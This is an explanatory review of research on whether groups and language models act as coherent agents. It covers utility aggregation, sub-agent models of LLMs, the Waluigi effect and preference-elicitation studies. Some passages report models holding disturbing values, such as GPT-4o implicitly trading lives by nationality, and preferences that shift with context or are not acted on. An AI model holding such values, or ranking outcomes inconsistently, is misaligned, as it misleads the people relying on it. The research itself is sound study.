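Harsanyi's theorem implies that a coalition that becomes a single maximiser has to maximise a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Ngo thinks this is too inflexible. Suppose Alice and Bob each value every extra slice of cake as much as the last. Whoever has the larger weight gets all the cake. If the weights are equal, the merged agent doesn't care who gets it, so even a tiny incentive could sway it. Alice and Bob could toss a coin, but the loser would want to back out. They might also want the merged agent to value fairness between them, but it can't do so if its utility function is just a weighted sum of theirs.

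A weighted sum also requires someone to know the members' utilities, and the members may lie about them. Ngo would prefer a coalition to agree on procedures that reward honesty, such as letting Alice cut the cake and Bob choose a piece. The members could also use such procedures for decisions they hadn't foreseen.

Critics reply that ideal bargainers would become a maximiser anyway, because they would accept only efficient deals, and those all maximise some weighted sum of their utilities, sometimes with a coin toss to break a tie. The cake example looks bad only because each slice is worth as much as the last. In Critch and Russell's version, the second half of the cake was worth less to each person than the first, so equal weights led to sharing.

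Ngo accepts this for ideal bargaining. In practice, he says, both would exaggerate how hard they are to please, and either would abandon the deal on learning that they would get no more cake. The critics' argument also assumes that the members agree about the facts. If they don't, the weights have to shift with the evidence, as Critch showed, and the merged agent has no fixed goal.

Another objection is that a coalition may collapse into rule by one member. Instead of continuing to bargain, the members could choose a leader at random, and the coalition would then have that leader's goal. Ngo answers that this is inefficient. With Critch and Russell's numbers, each person has an expected utility of 15 if a randomly chosen leader takes the whole cake, and 20 if they share it. He concedes that countries often fall into dictatorship but thinks other countries tend to overtake dictatorships. Even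 if he is right about countries, the parts of a single AI system may not face that kind of competition.

Ngo hopes to find one theory of agency that applies to the parts of a person, whole people, companies and countries, with each agent built from smaller ones. But evolution may have made these levels quite different. The parts of one body live or die together, so they have a stronger reason to cooperate than members of a community do.

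### Sub-agents as probabilities

*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2026) makes part of this idea precise by treating a sub-agent as a set of probabilities for the possible outcomes, such as the next word in a text. The paper borrows from active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which agents act to make their own predictions come true. A high probability for an outcome therefore means that the sub-agent both expects and favours it.

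To combine the sub-agents, Lee and colleagues take a weighted geometric average. For each outcome *o*, they raise each member's probability to the power of that member's weight and multiply the results:

P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × … ÷ Z,

where the weights β add up to 1 and dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This amounts to taking a weighted sum of the logarithms of the probabilities. Lee and colleagues chose logarithms because developers train language models to maximise the log probability of the text they see.

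A member's welfare from an outcome is the logarithm of the probability the member assigned to it. The member benefits from joining the group if its average welfare is higher when the group's probabilities determine the outcome than when its own do.

Suppose a language model contains a cautious character and a playful one, weighted equally, and can reply to a question in three ways.

| Reply | Cautious | Playful | Combined |
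|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 89.9% | 89.9% | 97.8% |
| Warning | 10% | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| Joke | 0.1% | 10% | 1.1% |

For the warning, the geometric average of 0.1 and 0.001 is 0.01. The joke also gets 0.01 and the plain answer gets 0.899, so dividing each by their total of 0.919 gives the last column. Each character's average score rises from −0.333 to −0.204 because each gives the other's speciality a very low probability, which leaves more probability for the plain answer that both favour.

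Tossing a coin to decide which character replies would be worse for both. The model would give a warning and a joke each about 5% of the time, and each character's score would fall to −0.561. Lee and colleagues prove that ordinary averaging of this kind always leaves at least one member worse off, unless all members are identical.

The paper also proves that two members with different probabilities can't both benefit when there are only two outcomes. The combined probability of an outcome always lies between the two members' own probabilities. If the cautious character assigns a 90% probability to a warning and the playful one assigns 60%, the combined probability is about 79%. This raises the playful character's score, because a warning was already its likelier reply, but lowers the cautious character's score. If they favoured opposite replies, both scores would fall.

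With three or more outcomes, some groups can benefit all their members, but others can't, whatever the weights. Even when a member benefits, one of its own parts may lose. This is a problem for Ngo's hope of a single theory for every level, since a bargain that is good for a person could be bad for one of their sub-agents.

The benefit is also rather odd, because the cautious character didn't need a partner to get it. It gains from the partnership only because the group makes its replies less varied. It could raise its score to −0.106 alone by always giving the plain answer.

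The mathematics also does not show that a language model contains sub-agents. Lee and colleagues prove that any set of nonzero probabilities can result from combining two different sub-agents, or any larger number. Kalai and colleagues similarly found that enough rankings can explain any pattern of choices.

### Wanted and unwanted characters

Training a model to be helpful sometimes makes it easier for users to draw out a hostile character. People call this the Waluigi effect, after the villainous counterpart of Luigi in Nintendo's video games. Lee and colleagues use their framework to suggest why it happens.

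If a developer gives more weight to a friendly character but keeps the model's overall behaviour close to what it was, something has to cancel out the extra friendliness. Suppose the friendly character moves the replies two units towards politeness per unit of weight, a hostile one moves them one unit away, and a neutral one has no effect. Adding 0.1 to the friendly character's weight moves the replies 0.2 units towards politeness. Adding 0.2 to the hostile character's weight moves them back, and the neutral character loses 0.3 so that the total weight stays the same. Lee and colleagues prove a general version of this, provided that no other friendly character loses weight.

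The result depends heavily on keeping the model's behaviour almost unchanged. Developers often limit how much training can change a model, so that it keeps its other abilities. But if they let the model become noticeably more polite, the hostile character needn't grow.

Lee and colleagues also compare two ways of making bad behaviour less likely, under the same small limit on how much the model may change. One only strengthens the friendly character. The other first brings out the hostile character and then suppresses it. They prove that the second method can reduce the probability of bad behaviour more than the first, using an approximation that holds only for small changes. They warn that "Luigi" and "Waluigi" are names for directions in a probability model, which may not match any character or mechanism that researchers could find inside a real language model.

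### When does a group count as one agent?

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) tests whether a group counts as one agent by comparing two models of it. The detailed model includes every member, while the simpler one treats the group as a single agent with a utility function. A translation rule matches changes in the detailed model, such as a change in one member's preferences, with changes in the simpler one. The group counts as one agent if the two models give the same result for every change the rule covers.

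This test is harder to pass than finding a utility function that fits a record of past choices, which is always possible. Jørgensen and colleagues also exclude trivial agents. Anything maximises a utility function that gives every outcome the same value, so they require an agent to behave differently in at least two situations.

Jørgensen and colleagues give the example of a common type of learning system with two parts, an actor and a critic. The critic aims to predict accurately how much reward each action will bring, and the actor chooses the action with the highest predicted reward. Neither part aims at the reward, but they prove that the pair counts as one agent that maximises it. A whole can therefore have a goal that none of its parts has. Harsanyi's weighted sum, by contrast, includes only what the parts already value.

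Jørgensen and colleagues also simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on how much to pollute, and taxes or campaigns can make particular citizens less keen on pollution. They trained a neural network to translate these changes into changes in each country's utility function, then checked whether the countries behaved as single agents would. They compared the errors with those from assuming that pollution never changes.

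| Voting rule | Error if countries are agents | Error if nothing changes |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens pay for their vote's effect on others | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| The middle voter decides | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| A randomly chosen citizen decides | 5.077 | 4.645 |

Treating a country as an agent predicts its behaviour well under the first two rules. When a random citizen decides, this approach predicts worse than assuming that nothing changes. Choosing a citizen at random resembles the loyal and impartial parts taking turns, which no single ranking could explain. But the approach may have failed partly because the translation was hard for the network to learn.

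A group that passes the test can be predicted as one agent, but passing doesn't show that its members would accept the group's goal as their own. For example, a country may behave exactly like an agent that likes pollution even though some of its citizens hate it.

### Do a language model's choices fit one utility function?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether one utility function could explain a language model's choices. They described 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, presenting each pair in both orders. They then fitted a utility function that allows for some randomness by giving each outcome an average utility and a spread. The larger the gap between two averages compared with the spreads, the more reliably the model should choose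 the outcome with the higher average. If the averages are 1 and 0 and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the first outcome 84% of the time.

Larger models fitted this pattern better. In the largest, preferences formed a cycle in fewer than 1% of sampled sets of three outcomes. The fitted utilities also predicted some answers to open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that coherent value systems emerge as models grow. Some of the values were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

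*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the basic procedure with seven newer models and four subjects: religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of choices left out of the fitting, and at least 88.9% for every model and subject. But it also reports a gap between these utilities and the models' behaviour, so a model may rank outcomes consistently when asked and still not act on the ranking.

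A fitted utility function can also hide a conflict. If a loyal character and an impartial one took turns answering, the model would choose each option half the time in every pair. The fit would then give the brother, the split and the strangers equal utilities, as if the model were indifferent. The larger models mostly favored one option too consistently for this explanation, at least when the question was asked in the same setting each time.

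One of Mazeika and colleagues' findings counts against a fixed goal. They asked models to choose between $1,000 now and other amounts up to five years later, and found that GPT-4o discounted the future hyperbolically. They take this to mean that it gives considerable weight to the distant future. But an agent that kept using the same hyperbolic formula as the payment date approached would reverse its preferences, as the smoker did.

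Small changes in wording have had mixed effects. *EconEvals* (2025) measured how patient six models were about money, and found that changing the names of the people in the question made little difference across 36 versions. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) asked models how much money would compensate a user for an inconvenience. Asking in a language other than English nearly always raised the amount, sometimes by up to a hundred times.

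A harder test changes what the model is doing when it chooses. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) gave five models choices between 50 outcomes in five settings. In four settings the model was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and in the fifth it saw only the question. Each model made 122,500 choices.

The broad order hardly changed. The rankings from different settings had an average correlation of 0.96, and saving lives generally stayed above receiving money. But 60.8% of the outcomes moved to a significantly different rank between at least two settings. Trhlik and colleagues also calculated exchange rates, such as how much money was worth one life. For a typical pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest.

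| Model | Outcomes that changed rank | Highest rate ÷ lowest, typical pair |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 1.69 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60% | 2.15 |
| Qwen3 30B | 70% | 2.33 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 60% | 2.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 3.68 |

Some of the changes affected important choices. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing a death in a particular world region for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other three settings.

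In a related experiment on which countries models prefer, Trhlik and colleagues checked whether ordinary randomness could explain such shifts. For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the setting made a significant difference in 37% of comparisons, compared with 10% for rewording the question and 5% for changing how randomly the model picks its words. Of the five models, the smallest was the least sensitive to the setting and Claude was the most sensitive. Mazeika and colleagues' finding that larger models are more coherent may therefore hold only within a single setting.

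Asking a model to play a character changes its preferences too. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) used choices among 6,000 tasks to fit separate utility functions to a model's ordinary assistant character and to six others, including an evil one, a slacker and a mathematician. Each character had its own pattern of preferences, and its favourite and least favourite tasks fit its description.

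It is less clear that these characters are sub-agents. Like Sebo's spy, a model writing a Reddit post may only be playing a part, choosing what it predicts a Reddit user would choose. Trhlik and colleagues didn't try to distinguish a change in the model's preferences from a change in its guess about what the user expects. One fixed aim, such as writing what the user asked for, might produce all five rankings. But that explanation is of little use unless it can predict the model's choices in a new setting.

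People also use language models to work out what somebody else wants. A program may use a model to estimate how much a traveller would pay for particular flights, fit a utility function to the estimates and then choose a flight for the traveller. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested six models on flights, apartments and hotels, and found large inconsistencies that no single utility function could reproduce. The inconsistencies were in the models' judgements about a person's preferences, so they don't show that the person is inconsistent. A program that relies on such judgements could misrepresent even a traveller whose ranking is perfectly stable.
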